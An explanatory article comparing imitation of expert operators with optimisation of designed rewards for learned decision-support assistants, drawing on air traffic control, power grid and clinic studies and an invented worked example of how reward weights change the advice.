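# Copying expert operators or optimising a designed reward in learned decision-support assistants

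## The choice between copying and optimising

A decision-support assistant is a computer system that proposes an action to a trained person, who accepts, changes or rejects it. Engineers are developing such assistants for air traffic control, intensive care, power grids and railways. Many newer ones learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, so their developers have to decide what the assistants should learn to propose. This can be what the trained person would have done, or whatever scores best on a formula that the developers wrote. The two kinds of advice often differ, and it is seldom obvious which is better.

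Researchers have studied the choice most directly in air traffic control. A controller watches a sector of airspace on radar and tells pilots what heading, speed and altitude to fly. Two aircraft are in conflict when their present courses would bring them closer together than the rules allow. The British air navigation provider NATS teaches its new trainees to keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart laterally or 1,000 feet apart vertically (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026, *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*).

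Today's tools predict flight paths and find conflicts, but they leave the controller to decide how to resolve them. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* describes a planned system for the control centre at Maastricht that would also indicate conflict-free options. Carvell and colleagues consider this prototype the closest anyone has come to automating the decision, but they add that it is not yet in operation and relies on hand-made rules of thumb. The evidence on learned conflict advice therefore comes from simulators, with real controllers handling simulated traffic.

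### What goes in, what comes out, and who decides

Here, the operator is the trained person who makes the decision and is accountable for it, such as a controller, a doctor or a grid dispatcher. The assistant is the learned system that advises the operator by proposing an action based on a description of the current situation.

The description of the situation given to an assistant can be small. In *Human-interpretable Input for Machine Learning in Tactical Air Traffic Control*, Nunes, Borst and colleagues (2021) gave their assistants a picture of 128 by 64 pixels. It shows the headings and speeds open to one aircraft, with the combinations that lead to a conflict marked as a blocked zone. The assistants output a change of heading. An assistant for a power grid needs much more information. In *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues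 list line measurements, the positions of circuit breakers, forecasts of supply and demand, maintenance plans and market signals. Their assistant would recommend ways to relieve an overloaded line. The measures open to grid engineers include switching connections, moving generation elsewhere and drawing on batteries.

Operators can agree with an assistant's proposal to varying degrees. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues describe two simulations in which professional controllers could accept the advised turn, adjust it by a few degrees, turn the same aircraft the other way, or give it a new altitude instead. In one of the simulations, controllers could also reject the advice outright, which let them move the other aircraft.

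The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes advice from automation by who decides and who acts. At Level 1 the human takes every decision and carries out every action. The assistants discussed here belong to Level 1B, "human cognitive assistance in decision and action selection". At Level 2 the system may select and carry out actions by itself while a human oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3 the system has full authority. EASA (2026) kept these levels in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September and added a lower level for systems that only gather and analyse information.

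An automatic controller can be judged by its actions alone, but an assistant also needs the operator, who has the final say, to accept its proposals. Even an excellent proposal achieves nothing if the operator rejects it, and considering it takes time. According to Nunes and colleagues, human controllers tend not to use solutions they cannot understand or monitor because they are responsible for the outcome. The practical case for copying is that operators are more likely to accept familiar proposals. However, an assistant that proposes only what the operator was about to do anyway adds little beyond speed and occasionally catching a lapse.

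### Two things to train for

A policy is a rule that gives the probability π(a | s) of each action a in each situation s. The operator policy describes what operators actually do, including their mistakes and habits, and developers usually estimate it from recorded choices.

Imitation learning trains an assistant to reproduce an expert operator's choices. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, define it by its data, a set of records such as pairs (s, a) of a situation and the action an expert took in it. The learner uses these records to approximate the expert's policy. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, is ordinary supervised learning, with the situation as the input and the expert's action as the correct output. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis stress that imitation learning is not, in general, meant to outperform the expert. An assistant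 trained this way learns the operator's judgement, including its limits.

Reinforcement learning, which does not require an expert, trains a policy to collect as much reward as possible, by trial and error or from stored records. Developers write the designed reward, a formula that scores each action or outcome. Since one instruction affects what happens minutes later, the policy is trained to maximise the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

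Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) give a small example of such a formula in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*. They simulated one aircraft crossing a square of airspace 40 nautical miles on a side, with a circular no-fly zone of 5 miles' radius in the middle. At each step the program could turn 5 degrees left, hold its heading or turn 5 degrees right. It scored 0 for a step towards the target and −2 for a step away from it. It lost 50 points for touching the edge of the square and 200 for entering the no-fly zone. It gained 200 points for leaving at the planned exit point and fewer for leaving to one side of it.

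Mehmeti and colleagues also say that the aircraft should not pass too close to the zone, but the training uses only their table of points, which does not include closeness. A path that skims the edge of the zone therefore loses no more points than one that leaves several miles of room. This does no harm in a toy problem, but it illustrates the central distinction between the true objective, which is what the operators and their organisation want achieved, and the designed reward, which only approximates it. Nobody has the true objective in writing, or they would use it as the reward. Recorded choices are also an imperfect guide to it, because operators have off days, work under time pressure and pick up habits from whoever trained them.

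Regulators are further along with copying than with optimising. EASA's March 2024 guidance dealt mainly with supervised learning and left reinforcement learning to a later edition. That edition, which EASA (2026) released for comment in June, is the first to cover it. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* had already described both kinds of advice in 2023, saying that future tools could suggest the best course of action for resolving a conflict "or alternatively propose solutions that the ATCO [air traffic controller] is familiar with".

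The European research project MAHALO, which ended in 2022, asked whether developers should build automation that matches human behaviour or automation that humans can understand, according to *A smart new system to support air traffic controllers*, a page on CORDIS, the European Commission's research portal. According to another CORDIS page, *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the team went on to test how automation matching controllers' strategies and explaining its advice affects their understanding, trust, acceptance, workload and performance.

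Explanation matters because an optimised proposal may look strange to the person who has to approve it. Nunes and colleagues, who worked on the project, hoped that a good enough explanation would let developers optimise for performance alone.

### Conformance and deviation

Conformance is how closely an assistant's proposal matches what the operator would have chosen. MAHALO's *High-level questions* calls the match "external, overt, and observable" because it concerns the solution on the screen, not how the machine arrived at it. An assistant that optimises a reward can therefore conform when its best-scoring action is the one the operator would have chosen. The match has several parts. In the experiment by Westin and colleagues, proposals could differ in their timing, in which aircraft should turn, in the direction and size of the turn, and in the intended closest point of approach (the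 smallest distance the two aircraft will reach).

It also matters whose choices the assistant has to match. Westin and colleagues compared three kinds of model. A personal model follows one operator's choices, a group model follows the pooled choices of many, and an optimised model follows a designed reward instead of any operator's choices. A group model can match a control room's average choices and still surprise a controller who works differently from their colleagues.

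The same operator can also make different choices in similar situations. A controller may turn an aircraft 10 degrees one day and 15 the next in much the same traffic, so advice within that range is hardly a disagreement. A proposal therefore counts as a deviation when it differs from the operator's own choice by more than operators' normal variation.

Designers can build operators' expertise into an assistant by using records of their work or by asking them for their judgement. In March 2025 the French civil aviation school ENAC and Airbus Defence and Space ran a trial for the JARVIS project, in which controllers with more than ten years' experience separated simulated traffic. ENAC (2025) describes three conditions: conflict detection alone, detection plus advice that a model had learned from real controllers' decisions, and detection plus advice based on expert judgement. Comparing the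 last two is useful because what experts do at work may differ from what they recommend when asked.

### An invented example

This invented example uses numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. Two aircraft at the same altitude are in conflict, and the legal minimum separation is 5 nautical miles. The controller can resolve the conflict with option H, the controller's habit, option O, a tighter and shorter manoeuvre, or option G, a longer way round. The record contains 100 such cases.

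| Option | Closest point of approach (nautical miles) | Extra flying (nautical miles) | Times chosen in 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 9 | 3 | 70 |
| O | 6 | 1 | 10 |
| G | 8 | 4 | 20 |

All three options are legal. H and O differ in safety margin and distance flown, so the choice between them depends on how much an extra mile of separation is worth. G is worse than H on both measures, since it leaves less separation and requires more flying, yet controllers picked it one time in five.

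An assistant that copies the most common choice proposes H. Suppose developers write a reward that requires 5 miles of separation and otherwise counts only the distance flown. An assistant that optimises this reward proposes O, which controllers chose in 10 cases out of 100.

### Four reasons for a disagreement

Such a clash between operator and reward can have four causes: the reward is wrong, the operator is wrong, the options are practically equal, or one side has information that the other lacks. Each calls for a different response, but in all four cases the log shows only that O was proposed and the controller chose H. Developers who attribute every such entry to human error will press controllers to follow a reward formula that may be faulty. If they always side with the controller, the reward serves no purpose.

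One possible cause is that the reward is incomplete. Controllers may keep 9 miles because a pilot can be slow to turn, or because wind can carry an aircraft off its expected track. Carvell and colleagues report that safe controlling, as NATS teaches it, goes well beyond the legal minimum. Trainees learn to leave the traffic so that separation should hold even if they issue no further instruction. The researchers also note that good controlling practice is hard to turn into numbers. A reward that counts only legality and distance leaves out these considerations. If that is the cause, O is poor advice however well it scores, and the developers should repair the reward before they use the assistant to challenge controllers' decisions.

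But the habit may be at fault. The 9 miles may date from older equipment, and 6 miles may be just as safe today. In that case H wastes fuel, and an assistant that copies the record will keep wasting it. Nunes and colleagues name this as the main disadvantage of fully conformal automation, and Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis likewise warn that learners can replicate the errors of imperfect experts, particularly in unusual situations. Here the assistant should depart from what the operator does, but in a way the operator has reason to accept.

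On a quiet night, with empty airspace and a flight ahead of schedule, H and O may serve the true objective about equally well. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis observe that some tasks demand the expert's exact path, while in others a different path to a similar result is valid. A formula that scores both options will still rank one first, even if the difference is tiny. In such cases, it is sensible to propose the habit. A controller who receives advice has to work through it and compare it with their own plan, an extra task that CORDIS mentions in its account of MAHALO, and proposing O would make that comparison harder for no benefit.

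The last cause is that the operator or the assistant has information the other lacks. Mussi and colleagues describe railway dispatchers who check an assistant's rescheduling proposals against contextual information that the system does not have. In air traffic control, the picture that Nunes and colleagues used as input does not show altitude, although altitude instructions are the most common way to resolve conflicts between cruising aircraft. It also does not show how the aircraft will get back on course afterwards. Conversely, an assistant may use a traffic forecast that is not on the controller's display. The remedy is to add the missing information to the assistant's input or to show the operator the information behind the proposal.

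Option G may be such a case. Perhaps a thunderstorm lay across the path of H on those 20 occasions, and the record has no column for weather. G would then have been the right choice each time, and an assistant given only the two distances would have advised against it.

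## Learning to copy the operator

An assistant that copies operators learns only from what its developers record. They record the operators' choices, describe the situation in which each was made, turn the choices into labels and fit a model to them. The assistant then proposes what the model predicts.

### From a recorded choice to a proposal

Guleria, Tran and colleagues point out in *A Machine Learning Framework for Predicting ATC Conflict Resolution Strategies* that archives of real flights hold no conflicts to learn from, because controllers have already resolved them. It is also hard to tell from these archives how any one controller works. Researchers therefore log people at a simulator. van Rooijen, Ellerbroek and colleagues (2020), in *Toward individual-sensitive automation for air traffic control using convolutional neural networks*, saved a picture of the traffic each time a participant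 gave a command. Guleria and colleagues stored aircraft positions every five seconds. They then compared each flight with the same flight without the controller's intervention, to work out when the controller had turned it, how far it strayed and where it rejoined its route.

The studies also differ in how they describe the traffic situation to the model. Van Rooijen and colleagues used much the same kind of picture as Nunes and colleagues, with colours to mark how soon each conflict would occur. They rotated every picture so that the aircraft pointed upwards, and cut off the lower half because aircraft rarely turn by more than 90 degrees. Guleria and colleagues used a table of numbers, including the angle at which the two paths cross, the distance to the sector boundary and the number of aircraft nearby. Guleria explains in a later thesis, *Enhancing Air Traffic Conflict Resolution Through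 Machine Learning* (2024), that the choice of numbers came partly from asking controllers what they consider.

The choices then become labels. Van Rooijen and colleagues split each command into its type (a new heading, a new speed or a direct route to a waypoint), its direction and its size. They sorted turns into three sizes: up to 10 degrees, 10 to 45 degrees, and over 45 degrees. This makes prediction easier, but turns of 11 and 44 degrees count as the same choice. Guleria and colleagues described a whole manoeuvre in five parts: which aircraft to move, when to start, what heading to give, how far to let the aircraft leave its track, and at which waypoint to bring it back.

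Fitting the model means adjusting its internal numbers, written θ, until it gives high probability to the choices in the record. For N recorded pairs of a situation sᵢ and an action aᵢ, behaviour cloning minimises the loss

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ).

A record adds 0.36 to the sum if the model gave the operator's actual choice a probability of 0.7, and 2.30 if the probability was 0.1. For numeric labels, such as a heading in degrees, developers often minimise the squared error instead.

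In the invented example from the previous section, controllers chose H 70 times, O 10 times and G 20 times in 100 cases. If the description doesn't distinguish these cases, the loss is lowest, at 0.80, when the model predicts exactly those frequencies. A more confident model that gives H a probability of 0.9 and splits the rest evenly has a loss of 0.97. The assistant proposes the most probable action, H, and agrees with the controller 70 times in 100. More training can't raise that figure, but adding a column for thunderstorms to the description might.

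### Errors that build up

The loss measures mistakes only in situations that the operator got into. Once someone carries out the assistant's proposal, it affects the next situation. A turn a few degrees too shallow can leave an aircraft where no recorded controller ever left one. The copy has little relevant training data there, so it is more likely to make another mistake. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau, 2026) describes how such deviations compound until the copy reaches situations it cannot reliably recover from.

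A classical bound limits the extra loss that copying errors can cause. Suppose a task takes T decisions in a row, each with a loss between 0 and 1, and the copy errs with probability ε at each step in the situations the operator encounters. In the worst case, the copy never recovers from its first error, so an error at step t adds a loss of up to 1 at each of the T − t + 1 steps from t onward. Summing over t gives an extra loss of at most ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2. This is usually rounded up to εT², so the possible extra loss grows with the square of the horizon T.

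The standard remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011. The developers let the half-trained copy act, ask the expert what they would have done in each situation it reached, add those answers to the record and train again. After enough rounds, ε measures errors in the situations that the copy brings about. The copy then does worse than the expert by at most about uεT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to this gap if the expert takes over afterwards. The bound grows in proportion to T as long as mistakes are recoverable. If a mistake is unrecoverable, u can be as large as the number of steps left, and DAgger loses its advantage.

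At an error rate of 1 in 100, a copy that never recovers from a mistake loses up to 0.55 steps on average over 10 decisions, and a copy that loses only one step per mistake loses 0.1. Over 20 decisions, the losses are up to 2.1 and 0.2. Doubling the number of decisions therefore nearly quadruples the maximum average loss for the copy that never recovers, but only doubles the average loss for the other.

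An assistant is less exposed to this problem than an automatic controller, because the operator corrects poor proposals one at a time and so keeps the traffic close to what the recorded data cover. The problem returns if operators accept almost everything, or if the assistant proposes a complete plan. Guleria and colleagues predict the five parts of a manoeuvre in sequence, using earlier predictions as inputs to later models, and they acknowledge that an early error carries through to the end. DAgger is also harder to use with human experts. Gawas and colleagues used computer programs as experts, which could label some 400,000 decisions. A human controller would have to say, in round after round, how to resolve traffic problems that a partly trained program had created.

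### One operator or many

Developers also have to choose whom to copy. A personal model needs a lot of data from one person who behaves consistently. A group model has more data but can average incompatible habits. If half the controllers in a group resolve a certain conflict by turning an aircraft 20 degrees left and the other half by turning it 20 degrees right, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the mean, 0 degrees, which leaves the aircraft heading into the conflict.

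Predicting left or right as a category avoids that absurd result, but other predictions can still be incompatible. Some controllers act early and need only a small turn, while others wait and turn sharply. Separate models for timing and turn size could predict a late start with a small turn, a combination that no controller would choose and that may not resolve the conflict. A chain of models like that of Guleria and colleagues reduces this risk because the model that predicts the heading takes the predicted starting time as an input.

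Van Rooijen and colleagues tested whether personal models are worth the effort. Their twelve participants were university staff and students, whose experience ranged from taking part in earlier experiments to a five-day course in area control. Each guided traffic through a simulated sector in four 20-minute runs, with no wind and every aircraft at the same altitude. Similar crossing conflicts came up repeatedly, so the researchers could check whether each person solved them the same way. For each participant, they trained separate image-recognition networks for type, direction and size on the first three runs and tested them on the fourth.

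They scored the predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for guessing. Plain accuracy would be misleading because if a participant uses heading changes 95% of the time, a model that always predicts "heading" is 95% accurate without having learned when the participant does anything else. The average scores were 0.76 for direction, 0.64 for size and 0.52 for type. Most networks scored above 0.95 on their training data, so they had partly memorised it.

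Personal models beat general ones by 0.08 on average. The gain reached 0.20 for one participant, but for two others the personal model did no better or even worse, possibly because those participants changed their approach in the last run. The first participant's model scored 0.72 on that person's own choices and only 0.37 on other people's. However, the researchers gave each general model no more examples than a personal model had, to isolate the effect of individual style. A developer could instead pool the data from all twelve people, which would provide about twelve times as much, and a general model trained on all of it might have closed the gap.

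Consistent participants were easier to copy, with a correlation of 0.75 between consistency and the models' scores. But van Rooijen and colleagues measured consistency mainly as the share of a person's commands that went to their favourite option, so someone who always turns aircraft left in one kind of conflict and right in another would count as inconsistent. Some participants also planned several moves ahead, for instance by steering an aircraft briefly into the blocked zone of a distant one to deal with a nearer one first. The network receives a picture of a single moment, which doesn't show the plan, so the manoeuvre looks like a mistake.

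Guleria worked with eight experienced controllers and a more realistic simulator of a sector of Singapore's airspace. Two controllers, A and B, knew the sector and resolved several hundred conflicts each. The other six did not, and resolved between 30 and 120 each. A, with 23 years' experience, usually moved the aircraft that would reach the crossing point later, and started 6.6 minutes before separation would be lost. B, with two years' experience, moved either aircraft, started 8.7 minutes before, and let the aircraft stray 16 nautical miles from its track, compared with A's 11. Because A and B differed and the other six produced similar solutions, Guleria built a personal model for each of A and B and one group model for the rest. The models were random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

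| | Controller A | Controller B | Six others, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts in the record | 612 | 571 | 398 |
| Correct aircraft | 94.6% | 92.7% | 93.5% |
| Average error in where the manoeuvre starts (nautical miles) | 4.3 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Average error in heading | 5.5° | 5.2° | 5.3° |
| Correct waypoint for rejoining the route | 93.9% | 99.2% | 77.1% |

Some of these figures may be weaker than they look. The inputs for predicting which aircraft to move include the initial heading of the aircraft the controller moved and its position when the manoeuvre began. A working assistant would not know either in advance, so the first accuracy figure may be too high. The heading errors are almost equal across the columns, but they matter more for the pooled group. A's average turn was 36 degrees, while the other six averaged between 11 and 18, so an error of 5.3 degrees is about a third to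 a half of their average turn.

The last row shows the effects of consistency and pooling. At one crossing, B brought aircraft back at the same waypoint every time, even when another would have served, while A used both. Among the six controllers whose data were pooled, two favoured one waypoint and a third switched between two, and the group model was wrong almost a quarter of the time. Guleria also blames the small and uneven samples. Personal models are commonly short of data, and the MAHALO project had the same problem. As a compromise, Guleria proposes training a general model on all the controllers' data and then fine-tuning it on each controller's own choices.

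Guleria also found that the predicted tracks were closer to the controllers' own than the fastest safe manoeuvres were. A predicted manoeuvre could still fail to keep the aircraft apart, in which case a separate routine widened it in steps of half a nautical mile until they were safely separated.

Afterwards A and B each reviewed 100 conflicts and chose between their own earlier solution, the model's prediction and the other controller's solution, shown in random order. A, who could pick several, included the prediction in 79 cases and chose B's solution alone in 3. B, who picked one each time, chose the prediction in 44 cases, A's solution in 32 and B's own in 24. With two controllers this is only suggestive, but on reflection B evidently did not always prefer the choices B had recorded earlier.

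### Whether a copy can beat its teacher

Power grids offer a good test of whether a copy can outperform the expert it learned from, because a simulator can run both on the same network and measure how long each keeps it working. In the two studies described here, the experts were computer programs, not human dispatchers, so the results show what copying can do in principle but not how well it captures human judgement.

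In *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions*, de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2024) trained a neural network on almost 200,000 decisions made by two teachers on a simulated grid with 14 substations. Each substation has two busbars, the conductors to which lines and generators connect, and switching a line from one to the other redirects the current. Both teachers did nothing until a line reached 97% of its limit. One, the greedy teacher, then simulated every possible switch and chose the one that left the busiest line with the lowest load. The other, the cautious teacher, chose the switch that left the grid best able to survive the loss of another line.

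| Program | Days completed, intact grid | Days completed, random line outages | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy teacher | 99.7% | 81.8% | 0.68 s |
| Cautious teacher | 100% | 92.4% | 4.7 s |
| Copy alone | 96.3% | 86.3% | 0.0006 s |
| Copy with simulation, greedy fallback | 99.9% | 93.8% | 0.03 s |
| Copy with simulation, cautious fallback | 99.97% | 95.2% | 0.09 s |

On the intact grid, the plain copy did worse than both teachers. Under random outages, it beat the greedy teacher but not the cautious one. The versions in the last two rows check each prediction in a simulation and call on a teacher when a line is overloaded. Under outages, both versions beat both teachers and took a small fraction of the cautious teacher's time. De Jong and colleagues did not expect this. They suspect that the network seldom selects rarely used switches, which may suit only a few situations,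 and so produces sturdier arrangements, but they have not tested this explanation.

The network reproduced only about 76% of the teachers' choices in the test data, yet it completed 96% of days on the intact grid, so many of its disagreements with the teachers must have been harmless. Others may have arisen because the teachers' simulations used forecasts of supply and demand that the network did not receive, which meant that two nearly identical inputs could have different labels.

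Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control*, changed what the copy learns from. Their teacher was another greedy program, on a grid of 118 substations with about 2,000 possible switches. To make a decision it simulates all of them, and an ordinary record keeps only the winner. Hassouna and colleagues kept every result and turned the results into soft labels, which spread the probability over all actions according to how well each one performed. For an action a that leaves the busiest line at a fraction ρ(a) of its limit, the label is

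Ψ(a | s) = exp((1 − ρ(a))/τ) / Σ exp((1 − ρ(a′))/τ), with τ = 0.01.

Suppose three switches would leave the busiest line at 80%, 81% and 90% of its limit. An ordinary, or hard, label puts all the weight on the first switch and treats the other two as equally wrong. The soft label puts about 73% of the weight on the first, 27% on the second and almost none on the third, so the network learns that the second is nearly as good as the first.

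On a scale where doing nothing scores 0 and completing every run scores 80, the teacher averaged 37.9. Two networks trained on hard labels did about as well, scoring 37.5 and 38.3. With soft labels, the same two designs scored 40.7 and 43.8. Hassouna and colleagues headline a 17% gain over the teacher. That figure comes from a variant that scored 44.4 and also simulated line failures before acting, but most of the improvement came from the soft labels.

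So a copy can beat its teacher, but in the clearest cases it had more than a list of the teacher's choices. De Jong and colleagues added simulation. Hassouna and colleagues, whose networks also checked their proposals by simulation, added the teacher's scores for every option it rejected. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis define learning a full distribution over actions as knowledge distillation, not imitation. A controller's decisions do not come with such scores. The nearest substitute would be to have many controllers solve the same conflict and count how often they make each choice, though a popular choice is not necessarily one that works.

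The best-performing teacher is not always the best one to copy. Gawas and colleagues simulated a clinic that assigns callers to four physicians or turns them away, with urgent patients tending to call late in the day. The teachers were again programs. One had perfect foresight of the day's calls and achieved an average cost of 1,299, while another planned against 30 sampled versions of the remaining day and achieved 1,647. The copy of the teacher with foresight averaged 2,137, but the copy of the planner averaged only 1,679. The teacher with foresight based its decisions on who would call later, and its copy did not have that information.

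DAgger reduced the cost of the copy trained on the foresight teacher by 8.5% and changed it by less than 1% for the other teachers. Among teachers that planned against sampled days, better planning did produce better copies. The copy's cost fell from 1,758 when the teacher used 5 samples to 1,679 when it used 30. Letting the planner stop within 10% of the best solution, instead of 1%, raised the copy's cost only slightly, from 1,671 to 1,716.

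Human operators are like the teacher with foresight whenever they know something that isn't in the record. A controller who has just heard a pilot report turbulence may make an excellent choice, but a model trained to copy that choice without the pilot's report may learn nothing useful, or learn the wrong thing.

### What copying adds and what it misses

When the teacher is a slow program, the most obvious benefit of copying it is speed. A human controller may already decide quickly, but a copy can show a familiar proposal before the controller turns to that conflict. It can also apply a person's methods to cases the person never demonstrated. Regtuit and colleagues (2018), in *Building Strategic Conformal Automation for Air Traffic Control Using Machine Learning*, found that learned strategies carried over to similar conflicts without new demonstrations, although they tested this only on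 simple traffic.

A copy can even be more consistent than the operator it imitates. Guleria also used reinforcement learning to train a program that was rewarded for staying close to controller A's tracks. It kept aircraft apart in all but one of 612 conflicts, and it solved similar conflicts in the same way where A's solutions varied. However, it did not always copy A faithfully, and at one crossing it turned aircraft the opposite way.

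The copy's consistency helps with occasional lapses. If a controller who normally turns the later aircraft behind the earlier one is about to send it in front, the copy will propose the usual turn and may prompt a second look. It cannot help with a mistake that the controller always makes, because the training data treats that mistake as the correct answer and the loss rises whenever the model predicts anything else. More data from the same person only reinforces the error. Adding colleagues' choices helps if most of them do not share the habit, but not if the whole control room learned it from the same instructors.

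Copying can still spread good practice from one operator to another. Guleria suggests using such models to train novices, and B, the less experienced of the two controllers, chose A's solutions in about a third of cases, often because they involved a shorter detour. But someone has to decide whose practice is good. A's aircraft strayed less from their tracks than B's, while the two controllers kept almost the same average separation, 8.5 and 8.8 nautical miles. Preferring A on those grounds means deciding how much distance and separation matter, which is the first step in designing a reward.

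## Writing a reward and tuning it with experts

A designed reward consists of terms and weights. Each term is a formula that measures one thing operators care about, such as distance flown, and its weight sets how much that thing counts. Developers can find many of the terms in a training manual. The weights are harder to find, because air traffic controllers seldom have to say how many extra miles of flying they would accept for one more mile of separation.

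### Terms and weights in practice

In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) publish every term and weight of their reward. They trained programs to guide two aircraft through an invented sector for 30 simulated minutes. Every six seconds a program could turn one of the aircraft 10 degrees left or right, or do nothing. Three terms then scored the result, each from −1 (worst) to 0 (best).

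The route term is exp(−(d/6)²) − 1, where d is an aircraft's distance in nautical miles from the centreline of its route. The term is 0 on the centreline, −0.22 at 3 miles and −0.94 at 10 miles, where the sector ends.

The command term is n/10 − 1, where n is the number of steps since the last command, and it stays at 0 once n reaches 10. If n is 0 when a command is given, a single command reduces the total reward by 5.5 points before the term returns to 0. Three turns on consecutive steps reduce it by 7.5 points, while three turns a minute apart reduce it by 16.5. The program therefore learns to give few commands and to make a large turn through consecutive commands.

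The safety term is (D/150 − 1) × exp(−(m/5)²), where D is the current distance between the two aircraft and m is their predicted closest approach if nobody gives another instruction, both in nautical miles. For aircraft 30 miles apart, the term subtracts 0.19 points a step if the predicted closest approach is 6 miles and 0.03 if it is 9 miles. In the invented example, option O has the 6-mile margin and H, the controller's habit, has the 9-mile margin, so this term would capture a difference that a reward based only on legality and distance would miss.

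The reward for each step is the route term plus 0.3 times the command term plus 2 times the safety term. At the end, the program gets 5 points each for reaching the right exit, staying inside the sector and giving each aircraft fewer than 30 commands, and another 20 for doing all three. Carvell and colleagues found the weights by testing a range of settings and checking whether the program met these final criteria.

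Small changes to the reward had large effects. In a simpler task without the safety term, a program trained with no penalty for commands gave an average of 113 commands in half an hour, because it kept weaving across the centreline. When the researchers gave the command term a weight of 0.25 and added the bonus for few commands, the average fell to 14.5. After training, they merged runs of identical turns into single instructions, such as "turn right 70 degrees", which halved the average to 7.2. This step didn't change the reward, so some of what controllers want may be easier to build into the form of the advice than into the reward.

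Adding the safety term upset this balance. The program then averaged 81 commands even after merging, or about 40 per aircraft, well above its limit of 30. It also lost separation in one of 100 test runs.

Tuning by trial and error is normal practice. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), researchers asked the teams behind published driving programs how they had arrived at their rewards. All eight teams that described the process had adjusted the reward by hand until the program drove acceptably. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) notes that this method can leave several workable rewards, each reflecting a different view of the task.

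Those views can differ widely, as they do for power grids. In *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025) collected the rewards that different teams wrote for much the same task of keeping a simulated grid running. One gives a point for every step the grid survives. Others give points for spare capacity on the lines or for low energy losses, and the penalty for a blackout ranges from nothing to 300 points. One reward combines four terms, including one for staying close to a reference layout, with weights of 30, 200, 20 and 3.

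Another reward in the survey adds 4 points whenever the program does nothing. Its main term gives 1.2 points when the busiest line is at 80% of its limit and −0.4 when it is at 120%. Bringing that line from 120% down to 80% therefore gains 1.6 points in that step but loses the 4-point bonus, so acting is worthwhile only if it is expected to avoid later penalties. The developers may have wanted a cautious program, but a grid engineer would have trouble telling from the 4 alone how cautious it is.

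### What rewards leave out

Many air traffic rewards omit things that controllers consider basic. Carvell and colleagues complain that earlier studies often ignore the number of commands, although each one takes up the pilot's and the controller's attention and occupies the radio frequency. They also criticise a reward that penalises only actual losses of separation, under which two aircraft can fly straight at each other and turn away at the last moment without penalty. Controllers would consider that extremely unsafe, because a missed radio call would leave no time to recover. The safety term described above instead penalises the predicted approach from the start.

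Their own reward still has gaps. It measures workload by the number of commands, so a routine turn counts as much as one that the controller has to work out under pressure. It represents the next sector only by an exit point and an altitude, and doesn't account for how busy that sector is or whether its controller will have to undo the turn as soon as the aircraft arrives. Developers could add a term for each omission, but each new term needs a weight and may stop the existing weights from working, as the safety term did.

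### How one weight decides the advice

The invented example shows how much can depend on a single weight. Suppose the reward is

R = −(extra miles flown) − w × (miles by which the closest approach falls short of 10).

H adds 3 miles and leaves 9 miles of separation, a shortfall of 1, so it scores −3 − w. O adds 1 mile and leaves 6, a shortfall of 4, so it scores −1 − 4w. G, the long way round, adds 4 miles and leaves 8, a shortfall of 2, so it scores −4 − 2w.

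| Weight w | H | O | G | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −3.5 | −3.0 | −5.0 | O |
| 0.6 | −3.6 | −3.4 | −5.2 | O |
| 0.7 | −3.7 | −3.8 | −5.4 | H |
| 1 | −4.0 | −5.0 | −6.0 | H |

O scores higher than H when −1 − 4w is greater than −3 − w, or when w is less than 2/3. Above 2/3, H scores higher. G never scores highest, because it always scores 1 + w less than H. Raising w from 0.6 to 0.7 therefore changes the assistant from one that departs from the controllers' habit to one that follows it, and few people could say in advance which value is right.

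The shape of the term also matters. If the developer measures the shortfall below 7 miles instead of 10, H has no shortfall and O has a shortfall of 1. O then wins until w reaches 2.

Changing the reward can also change which kind of assistant looks better. In *CoupVisor*, Huynh (2026) built an adviser for Coup, a bluffing card game, and compared behaviour cloning with reinforcement learning on simulated games. The first reward counted coins gained and players eliminated, with a bonus for choosing the recorded move. Under this reward, cloning averaged 1.04 points per game, the reinforcement learner −0.29 and random play −0.60. Huynh then switched to a reward that gave one point whenever the chosen move matched that of a player who went on to win. The reinforcement learner now scored 6.74 and cloning 3.38.

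Huynh concludes that the reward, not the algorithm, decided the outcome. But the reinforcement learner trained for 100 games under the first reward and 1,000 under the second, which weakens the evidence for this. Both rewards also give points for matching recorded moves. In the published code, the coins and eliminations come from the record whatever the learner chooses, so it could only improve its score by matching more moves, which cloning trains for directly. The second reward made the learner imitate winners, and its higher score doesn't show that it would win more games.

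Both rewards in the comparison also omitted a penalty for breaking one of the rules of Coup, which forces a player with ten or more coins to make one particular move. The learner chose a different move in 151 of 181 such positions.

### Asking experts and showing them results

The simplest way to involve experts is to ask them what they are trying to achieve. Developers take the reward's terms from interviews and training manuals and turn them into formulas. Carvell and colleagues, for example, matched the tasks in their study to the British controllers' manual, which requires safe, orderly and expeditious control.

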